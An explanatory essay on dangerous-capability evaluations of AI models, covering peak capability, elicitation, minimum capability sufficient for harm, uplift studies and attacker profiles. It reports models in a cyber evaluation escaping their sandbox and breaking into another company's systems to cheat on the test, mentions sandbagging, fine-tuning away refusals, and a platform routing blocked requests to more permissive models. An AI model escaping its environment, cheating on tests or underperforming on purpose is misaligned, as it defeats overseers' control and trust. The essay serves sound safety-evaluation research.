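# Measuring the minimum capability sufficient for harm in dangerous-capability evaluations

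## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable serious harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Most tests of AI models measure ordinary usefulness, such as whether a model writes working code or answers medical exam questions correctly, while these evaluations measure how much the same skills would help someone who wanted to hurt people. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to add, and how tightly to guard its weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run and modify the model. Governments use the results to judge how fast the risks are growing.

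*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for any tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. It also proposed that the results inform decisions about training and release. The first company frameworks, which tie safeguards to test results, date from the same year. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, cites two frameworks from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and one from the non-profit evaluator METR.

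Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception and political strategy. Companies focus on fewer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) surveyed the twelve developers with published safety policies and noted that nearly all the policies cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Within CBRN, biology gets the most attention. Many developers also test whether a model can do AI research by itself, which is a separate concern from misuse.

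Cyberattacks and biological attacks pose different problems for a tester. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack directly because the attack takes place on computers, but it can only advise on a biological attack, which needs materials, equipment and someone to do the physical work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point about uranium enrichment, which a model may explain without supplying any centrifuges.

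Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests. Most developers keep the team that assesses their models apart from the team that builds them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. Government institutes test other people's models. The best documented is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has run evaluations since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on work with more than 30 systems. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Independent evaluators, such as METR and the security firm Irregular, work with developers or governments. None of these groups can certify a model as safe, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating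 frontier AI systems* (2024) described the science as too young for that.

### How evaluators test

A good evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. Domain experts then look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most would-be attackers. If they believe that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the evaluation should test whether a model can supply that skill. Testing this on the real task would be too dangerous, so evaluators build a proxy task, a safe substitute for the harmful one. They then have to show that success on the proxy is evidence of success on the real task, which is the subject of much of the argument over evaluation results.

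Question sets are the cheapest tests. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions from PhD-level virologists on the know-how needed to fix failing experiments. AISI's own sets use open-ended questions, and another AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. Specialists in their fields, most with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first reached the expert level in 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded it by up to 60%. The models worked alone under test conditions, and AISI warned in 2024 that automated testing does not mirror real use and cannot support strong claims without other evidence.

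In agent tasks, the model has to act rather than just answer questions. Evaluators give it tools, such as a command line, and a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan and act over many steps without a person. In cybersecurity, the usual format is "capture the flag", where the model must find text hidden in a target computer system. Larger versions simulate a whole network. These tests also carry risks. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

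In expert red-teaming, a specialist probes the model. They may work through the defined steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. This tests the model in more depth than a question set but covers fewer topics, and AISI notes that each scenario usually gets only one trial. The result also depends a good deal on the expert. A virologist who knows exactly what to ask may get information from a model that an amateur never would, so red-teaming is better evidence of what the model can do than of what an amateur could do with it.

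The fourth kind of test, the human uplift study, is the only one designed to measure what amateurs can do with a model. Researchers give one group access to the model and a second group only the ordinary alternatives, usually internet search, then compare how well the groups do on the same proxy task. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. Those tools and the knowledge they provide are the baseline, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as public documents, search engines and existing software. The studies are slow and expensive, and their results so far vary by task, with clearer gains in written work than in laboratory work.

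Participants in a rigorous study get a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to find all of these alone, so the study may make the task look easier than it is. A small study can also err in the other direction by missing a real effect.

Because some methods take much more time and effort than others, AISI has experimented with using them in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. A worrying or surprising result leads to closer manual work and, in the most serious cases, to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. We don't yet know whether the quicker tests can reliably predict the results of the slower ones. This matters because a model that looks harmless in the first tier may never reach the last.

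### Three quantities

Definitions of a capability evaluation vary. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies with human subjects, on the grounds that they measure the effect of a system's help and not the system itself. AISI and the developers include these studies. The different definitions involve three separate quantities, which discussions of AI risk often conflate.

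Peak capability is the best performance a model can reach on a task with its safety refusals removed and good tools supplied. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that performance through better instructions, tools or further training. Minimum sufficient capability is the lowest level of model performance that would let a given actor carry out a given harm that was previously out of reach. Realised assistance is the help a particular user actually gets from the model.

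An invented scale shows how far apart they can be. Suppose we could count in points the technical help a harmful task requires. The figures don't represent any real model or weapon.

| Quantity | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Peak capability of the model | 70 |
| Help that a novice needs for the task | 40 |
| Help that the novice obtains from the model | 30 |

Suppose a harmful task requires a capability score of 40. An evaluator who measures the model's peak capability finds a score of 70 and concludes that the model is dangerous. A second evaluator, who watches novices use the model, finds a score of 30 and concludes that it is not. Neither has made a mistake. The first has shown that the model can provide enough help for the task, and the second has shown that these novices could not get that help from it on this occasion.

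Write *P* for the peak, *M* for the minimum that suffices and *A* for the assistance a user obtains. Since nobody can get more out of a model than its best, *A* is never larger than *P*. That leaves three cases:

- If *P* is below *M*, the model cannot supply enough help to anyone in the novice's position, and both evaluators call it safe for this task.
- If *A* is at or above *M*, the novice already gets enough, and both call it dangerous.
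- If *M* lies above *A* and no higher than *P*, the verdicts conflict.

The choice of what to measure therefore matters only in the third case, which becomes more common as the gap between *P* and *A* widens. The gap is wide when experts can get far more out of a model than other users can. Better interfaces, or instructions that skilled users share, can narrow it without any change to the model.

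The peak is also a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose a second model peaks at only 50 but is easier to use, so the same novice gets 45 points out of it. Ranking by peak would rate the first model as more dangerous, but only the second brings the novice past the threshold for harm.

The 40 in the example applies to one actor. CSIS uses the metaphor of a ladder and a gate, where the gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible and every actor already has part of the ladder in the form of training, money or equipment. A microbiologist with a laboratory needs less help from the model than a novice does, so *M* might be 10 for the microbiologist. Someone who could already cause the harm unaided doesn't need the model to make it possible, but the model may still make the harm faster or larger.

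Uplift differs from all three. If the novice can get 25 points with a search engine and 30 with the model, the uplift is 5. The size of the uplift doesn't determine whether someone can do the task. If the task requires 40 points, someone who goes from 35 to 45 becomes able to do it, while someone who goes from 5 to 25 gains twice as much and still can't.

Real evaluations have no such scale. Evaluators can only estimate *P*, and their estimates tend to be too low because better instructions or tools might have drawn out more capability. AISI acknowledges that its results may understate the ceiling. *A* varies from user to user. *M* is the hardest to determine because it depends on the actor, the harm and the actor's other resources, and no safe experiment measures it directly.

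### Why the difference matters in practice

Company frameworks tend to define danger by what people could do with a model's help. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written into a framework in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. A typical threshold concerns whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reduces the developers' frameworks to similar requirements for an uplift study: the users must be non-experts, the help must enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the gain must be large enough to matter. These requirements describe *A* compared with *M*. But question sets and agent tasks, which evaluators can run quickly on every new model, measure something closer to *P*.

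Evaluators usually link test results to a capability threshold by choosing an indicative threshold in advance, a test score that signals the capability threshold may have been reached. Expert performance is a common choice. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that if a novice with a model still performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, those tasks probably remain a bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. If an attacker could succeed with considerably less than expert skill, a model could provide enough help to cause harm before its users reached the threshold on a test calibrated to experts.

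International guidance offers sensible advice for evaluation in general, but it does not settle whether a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure the most a model can do or the lower point at which its help becomes useful to an attacker. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), which summarises discussions among institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testing best-case performance or performance in expected real use, depending on the objective. The network's later manual, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper bound.

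A developer that measures only a model's peak capability may withhold a useful model that no novice could have exploited. If it measures only what novices can do today, it may publish weights that nobody can recall and learn a year later that novices have become better at using them. The choice of measure matters most when a developer tries to rule out a capability by showing with adequate confidence that the model lacks it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 either that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not exclude the possibility that the models had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that anyone could use the models to do harm.

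## Why do evaluators try to find the most a model can do?

A developer tests a model over a short period before release and then relies on the results for as long as people use the model. Anyone who later misuses it may have more time, better tools and different ideas. Evaluators who want to show that a model is safe therefore look for the most it can do. If the best available methods can't get the model to perform a harmful task, an attacker's methods probably can't either.

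On the invented scale from the last section, the harmful task needs 40 points of help (*M*). Suppose evaluators get 35 points out of the model (*E*), but an attacker with better tools gets 45 (*A*). The model was dangerous all along, and the evaluators missed it. To rule out the harm, they have to show both that *E* is below *M* and that *A* is no higher than *E*. The closer they push *E* to the model's true peak, the safer it is to assume that no attacker will score higher.

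Some attackers will be skilled and patient. If a model refuses a request, they can reword it or try again the next day, and they need to succeed only once. A test that allows one attempt per question is a poor measure of what they could get the model to do.

Methods of getting more out of a model also improve after release, even if the model itself stays the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who relied on the first result would have greatly underestimated the model.

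Access to a model can also change. While the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can train away the refusals, and nobody can stop them. Developers who publish weights accept this, and other developers could face it if their weights are stolen. Evaluators learn very little about either situation by testing a model with its refusals in place.

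A low score is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, left out a tool or stopped it too early. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. High scores don't have this problem, because a model that did the task must be able to do it.

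### How OpenAI defines its target

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says its tests are meant to measure everything that the attacker described in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. Evaluators use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, evaluators also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), because an attacker could do the same.

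This is a peak relative to an assumed attacker. OpenAI describes its methods as approximating the high end of what it expects attackers to manage, given the access they will have. On the invented scale, that is the highest *A* those attackers could reach, and it may be well below *P*, the most that anyone could ever get. The same model can have a lower target if people can only use it through a chat service and a higher one if they can download it. If OpenAI underestimates attackers' money or skill, its staff can follow the policy exactly and still stop too soon.

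OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capability that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It says that it takes this uncertainty into account and repeats its evaluations as needed. It kept this position in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The tests aim to measure the full capability of an attacker using the model, but OpenAI accepts that they may fall short, and the size of any shortfall is a matter of judgement.

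A model might also perform worse in a test than it would in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to look for a form of elicitation that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. It would then be relying on an estimate, since nobody would have observed the model's best performance.

The 2025 policy may not last much longer. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

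Other developers have said less about which attackers they are trying to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside grading exercise, gave one developer half marks for how well it justified that its elicitation matched an attacker's. The developer listed its methods and said these should avoid underestimating the model, but it did not relate them to how hard attackers would try.

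### How much does elicitation change the result?

Much of the recent evidence concerns computing power. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model can process in one attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular tested higher limits. They ran older models and models released in November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than evaluators typically do. Both generations improved with the larger budgets, and the newer models improved more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

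AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so an evaluator looking for the peak has no obvious place to stop. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so each doubling adds a little over five points. If the trend held that far, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

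At the 50-million-token limit, the attempts cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators need many tasks, and repeated attempts at each, to measure a success rate reliably. An attacker who wants one success doesn't have to pay for that measurement.

AISI later ran the same kind of experiment on software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that capability is better understood as a curve of performance against computing power than as a single score, and that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget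 of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it appears to extend beyond anything the models attempted. According to AISI, the longest task in that suite in May 2026 was 12 hours. The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, provides more direct evidence. None of the models that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Small budgets also make progress look slower. Over the past year, the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

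Extra computing power helps more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's account, covers seven benchmarks. The budgets that evaluators usually report missed a good deal of performance on cyber tasks, hard mathematics and a set of very difficult academic questions, but much less on two software engineering tests and on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check a laboratory procedure in the same way. None of the seven benchmarks tests laboratory biology, so the evidence that ordinary budgets understate a model's abilities is strong for cyberattacks but still limited for biological attacks.

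### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is poor evidence of safety when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

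The OpenAI team assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The team then did what this attacker might do, using the company's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing requests. They also trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag exercises.

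Scores rose substantially in biology. On long-form questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had aimed some of the training at that weakness.

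It also did no better overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for biology. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal, and the trained model was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from China, with browsing.

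In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, which more training in cybersecurity did not fix.

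Attackers can try again after failing, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises, and got 367. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system without being noticed probably could not. So the most an attacker can get out of a model depends partly on where the attack takes place.

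According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this much fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High threshold in either field.

The study is a good example of peak measurement because Wallace and colleagues specify who the attacker is and then seriously try to act like one. They may still have missed the peak, since they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison understates what those models could do. They warn against looking only at how much each release adds to what is already available, because a series of small additions could take open-weight models past a threshold without any one release standing out.

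The cyber result is also dated. AISI and Irregular found that larger budgets rarely made much difference before the models of November 2025, because earlier models soon got stuck. Although a failed attempt to raise a model's cyber scores in August 2025 is reasonable evidence about that model, it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Can evaluators still outperform attackers?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but can never establish an upper limit. They make a partial exception for misuse, because there evaluators only have to worry about what people can get out of the model. But this exception requires evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, a demanding condition that corresponds to *A* being no higher than *E*.

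Evaluators can draw out at least as much capability as attackers could if they have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusals or the ability to fine-tune it. An attacker who steals the weights gets both, so any safety argument that relies on this advantage also relies on keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but might not match states, whose abilities are secret. They considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats or failing to draw out everything the models could do.

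The logic still holds, but the difficulty of meeting the condition has changed. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that publishing the weights would put attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators. The gpt-oss study suggests that this is too pessimistic about most attackers, who don't have a leading developer's staff and training methods. But OpenAI had that advantage in August 2025, and people can still download the weights and apply methods invented since. An evaluation done before release can't account for those newer methods unless someone keeps repeating it.

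AISI's findings show how easily evaluators can give a model less computing power than its users could. If a long attempt costs about $10, a hobbyist can outspend a professional evaluator who used the standard budget. Evaluators can address this by testing with larger budgets, as AISI now does, but testing every important task this way gets expensive.

Barnett and Thiergart also gave a reason to worry less about the strongest attackers. A state might prefer to use its own experts rather than pay to draw out the abilities of a model no better than a skilled human. They expected this to change once models offered new abilities or dangerous automation at scale, and in cybersecurity it seems to have changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that, with the right tools and access, the new model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to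 exploit them without a person guiding each step. A state would have strong reason to pay to draw out the abilities of such a model.

Attackers also don't have to wait long for a comparable model they can run themselves. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones.

Evaluators who spend enough on the tests can still plausibly get more out of a closed model than the amateurs and small groups who attack it. But they cannot show that they have gotten more out of a model than a state could, or than everyone who might work on published weights over several years.

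### Does the assumed attacker exist?

Peak testing can also go wrong in the other direction, by describing an attacker who doesn't exist. Zhang bases the financial tiers in his taxonomy of attackers partly on an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacker in the gpt-oss study would spend at least twenty times that on computing alone. Some groups have spent more, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, whose sarin programme cost about $69 million in today's money. But few people who want to kill on a large scale have that kind of money and expertise in machine learning, yet still need a chatbot's help with the biology.

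How much this matters depends on the result. If a model stays below the threshold even after a million-dollar effort, an attacker with less money should get less out of it, so the exaggeration does no harm. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about their data, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. But if the model does well, the objection is serious, because success under ideal conditions doesn't show that a novice could achieve the same. OpenAI accepts that some of its own tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has reached the threshold.

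The other reply is that an attacker doesn't need to be an expert. One skilled person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and post the result for anyone to use, including novices, and Wallace and colleagues note that people have already done this with many models. This is a strong argument for testing for the most an open-weight model can do. It is weaker for closed models, because the developer can see what users are doing and block a method once it spreads.

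In a paper that appeared online in August 2026, Zhang proposes that evaluators state in advance which attacker they are testing for. He describes attackers by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, each divided into four or five tiers. The effort put into elicitation should match the tier. A test for the least sophisticated attackers would try only different ways of wording a request, while one for people who can modify the weights could include fine-tuning and elaborate scaffolds. Evaluators would record their choice before they began, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial, so that they could not change the attacker to suit the result.

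Developers could describe attackers much more precisely than they do now. Among the twelve safety policies that Zhang surveyed, the one from the start-up Magic was unusually specific. It described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing on an attack. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. These details affect evaluation results. Zhang asks whether evaluators should count success within five attempts or within a hundred, and the estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss shows how much the result could depend on that choice.

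Zhang built the proposal from existing literature and illustrates it with two invented attackers, so we don't know how well it would work in a real evaluation. A developer could declare a weak attacker to make the test easier to pass, and a public record would expose that choice but not prevent it. The tiers also stop being separate when skilled people share their work. Because anyone can download published weights, the sensible choice for an open-weight model is the most capable attacker who might plausibly want it, so evaluators would again be measuring something close to the peak. The proposal seems most useful for closed models, and for working out which attackers we should worry about when a result is concerning.

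### What happens when models pass the tests?

A test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. In early 2025, Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how AI companies had justified their releases by pointing to what their models could not do. That was already becoming difficult. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, predicted that arguments based on what models cannot do would fail within a year.

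That prediction was roughly right for cybersecurity. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the small token budget. The tasks were too short to show where the models would begin to fail. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold, and a few weeks later it concluded that the model had. Thorough elicitation brings this point forward because it aims to raise scores.

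Evaluators can respond with harder tests, such as larger simulated networks, but these take longer to build and run, and models may soon pass them too. Evaluators can also accept that the model is capable and test its safeguards instead. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the safety argument then changes from a claim that the AI can't do dangerous things to a claim that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. At the time, he thought the field was "not at all" ready for that change.

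Testing a very capable model at its full ability is also risky. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full cyber abilities.

A developer can still learn from a saturated test that it can no longer base its safety case on the model's lack of skill. The test is much less useful for judging how dangerous the model is, because it no longer distinguishes between capable models.

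## How much capability is enough for harm, and for whom?

An evaluator can also start by asking what has been stopping the attacker. If a novice always gets stuck at the same step, a model that can get them past that step is dangerous in their hands, whatever else it can do. Suppose the novice needs 40 points of help on the invented scale. A model that can give at most 45 might be enough, even if the newest models can give up to 90. Once the novice can get those 40 points, a better model no longer changes whether they can do the task, though it may make them faster or more reliable.

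This also makes saturated tests less of a problem, because the evaluator only needs to know which models have reached the minimum, not how far the best ones exceed it.

A single step can matter a lot when every step of an attack must succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models some attacks this way and calculates the overall chance of success as the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. For example, an attacker with a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 5% chance at a fourth has an overall chance of about 3.6%. If a model makes one of the easy steps certain, this rises only to about 4%. If the model instead raises the chance at the hard step from 5% to 50%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to about 36%.

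Even with the model's help, the attacker in the last case fails the hard step half the time, but that help makes the attack a realistic prospect. A model that helped very well with only the easy steps would score well on many tests but add little danger.

### What the attacker already has

The metaphor of ladders and gates comes from an August 2026 CSIS post by Carter Musheno, an intern in its Strategic Technologies Program. An actor's existing rungs can include expertise, money, materials, staff, official authority or a means of distribution. A model can add rungs by supplying information, writing code, making plans, diagnosing failures or doing the work faster. The height of a gate represents only how hard the harm is to bring about, so evaluators have to judge severity separately.

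Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, and proposes that evaluations measure six things:

1. The harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible.
2. The actor, and the resources that the actor already has.
3. Which bottleneck the model gets the actor past, or makes easier to pass.
4. How much faster, larger, more dependable or harder to detect the harm becomes, and how much less skill it takes.
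5. What people still have to do themselves, and which physical obstacles are left.
6. Whether the same capability also strengthens the defence.

An ordinary benchmark usually records only whether a model can complete a task, which reveals little about whether someone could use the model to cause harm. When a result looks impressive, it is useful to ask which constraints the user would still face. A model can write propaganda for someone with no audience, or help design an experiment for someone with no materials, and neither person is much closer to doing harm.

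The change a model makes in speed, scale or concealment matters for people who could already cause the harm. An evaluation that tested only for new attackers would miss a state that used a model to do in a month what used to take a year.

Effects on defence are harder to account for. Hugging Face reported that AI helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days after the OpenAI models broke in. This speed is a good reason to give defenders access to such models, but it doesn't change what an attacker could do with a model on the day it is released. Musheno does not apply the six measures to a particular model or explain how to weigh them against one another. They work better as a list of what evaluators should have to state than as a method of measurement.

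### More than one route to the same harm

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) points out that different combinations of capabilities can usually realise the same threat. Each combination has its own minimum requirements, so most harms have several possible minimums rather than a single number. A model that meets any one set of requirements is capable enough for harm.

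In the invented example below, A, B and C are three unnamed skills, and both routes lead to the same harm.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 requires | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Route 2 requires | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model X scores | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Y scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model Z scores | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model X has the highest single score and the highest total, but it can't complete either route because it falls short on B for Route 1 and on C for Route 2. Model Y never scores above 2, yet it meets every requirement of Route 2. Ranking these models by their best result would wrongly treat X as more dangerous than Y.

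This makes it harder to rule out a capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which can show that risk is low because a model lacks a skill the attacker needs. That works only if every route requires the skill. In the example, a low score on C rules out Route 2 but not Route 1.

The Forum also warns that attackers could combine models with complementary strengths. Neither X nor Z is enough to complete Route 1 by itself, but someone could complete it by using X for A and Z for B. Developers normally test their own model in isolation, so each could correctly report that its model was not enough.

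Irregular treats the list of routes to harm as a separate input from the test scores. Its method converts success rates at different levels of difficulty into a capability level, and threat models are left to other work. Nobody can be sure that a list of routes is complete, and a missed route may lower the minimum capability needed for harm but can't raise it. The lowest requirement on the list is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum.

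### Why attackers need different amounts of help

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses what a user can do with AI as a function of the user's own ability, the AI's capability and the user's access to outside resources. The function allows for AI making a user's performance worse. It is only schematic, but it shows why we can't judge how dangerous a model is from its score until we know who is using it.

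Novices lack the most: knowledge, the judgement to tell good advice from bad, and often practical skill and equipment. The minimum model capability that would enable them to cause harm is therefore high, but there are a lot of them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that only a small share of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace that expertise would remove the first limit. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat.

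Trained specialists already have the knowledge and may work in a laboratory. They are more likely to lack time, assistants or experience in a neighbouring field. Some capabilities are useful only to them. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. The project required expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the models alone would have been of little use to a novice.

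Well-funded groups can buy equipment and hire people but may not find enough people with the right skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided weapons. The members already had the hardware and relevant expertise. They ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a separate job. Their field test appears to have failed. For a group like this, the amount of work a model can do may matter more than whether it knows any particular fact.

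Skilled groups also have less room to improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected expert judgements about how AI would affect the first stage of a break-in by attackers who already succeeded at it 60% of the time. The experts thought this high starting point limited what AI could add. Even perfect help could raise the success rate by only two thirds, to 100%, whereas someone who starts at 1% could improve many times over. The attackers in the study belonged to the third of five tiers that RAND, a research organisation, uses to describe cyber threats. Zhang summarises this tier as criminal syndicates and insiders. The second tier is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

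States have money, facilities and legal authority, but not all of them have top experts. Karnofsky suggests that a government with a secret weapons programme might find using AI easier and less risky than recruiting such experts. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. AI advice that is useless to almost everyone else could therefore matter a great deal to one of these governments.

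No single minimum applies to every actor. A developer that sets its threshold at the 40 points a novice needs will miss models that are dangerous in the hands of a microbiologist who needs only 10, but with a threshold of 10 it may have to restrict almost every model that is useful in biology. It is more sensible to set several thresholds, each for a named actor and outcome, and accept that they will require different safeguards.

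These classes are also becoming harder to tell apart in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker, several individual criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-backed groups. This is the company's own assessment of cases it chose as notable, with no comparison group, but the cases suggest that a threat model based on what amateurs could do last year may already be wrong.

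### Five cases involving trained scientists

Anthropic's September report also offers unusual evidence about trained users in biology. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support developing biological weapons but can also have peaceful uses. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

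The help they got varied. One researcher spent weeks planning and analysing work with Claude, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the exchanges to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. Someone else used a much newer model, through a reseller, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In another case, the safeguards blocked requests for help with a grant application, and the operator of the platform the scientists used arranged to send such requests to more permissive models.

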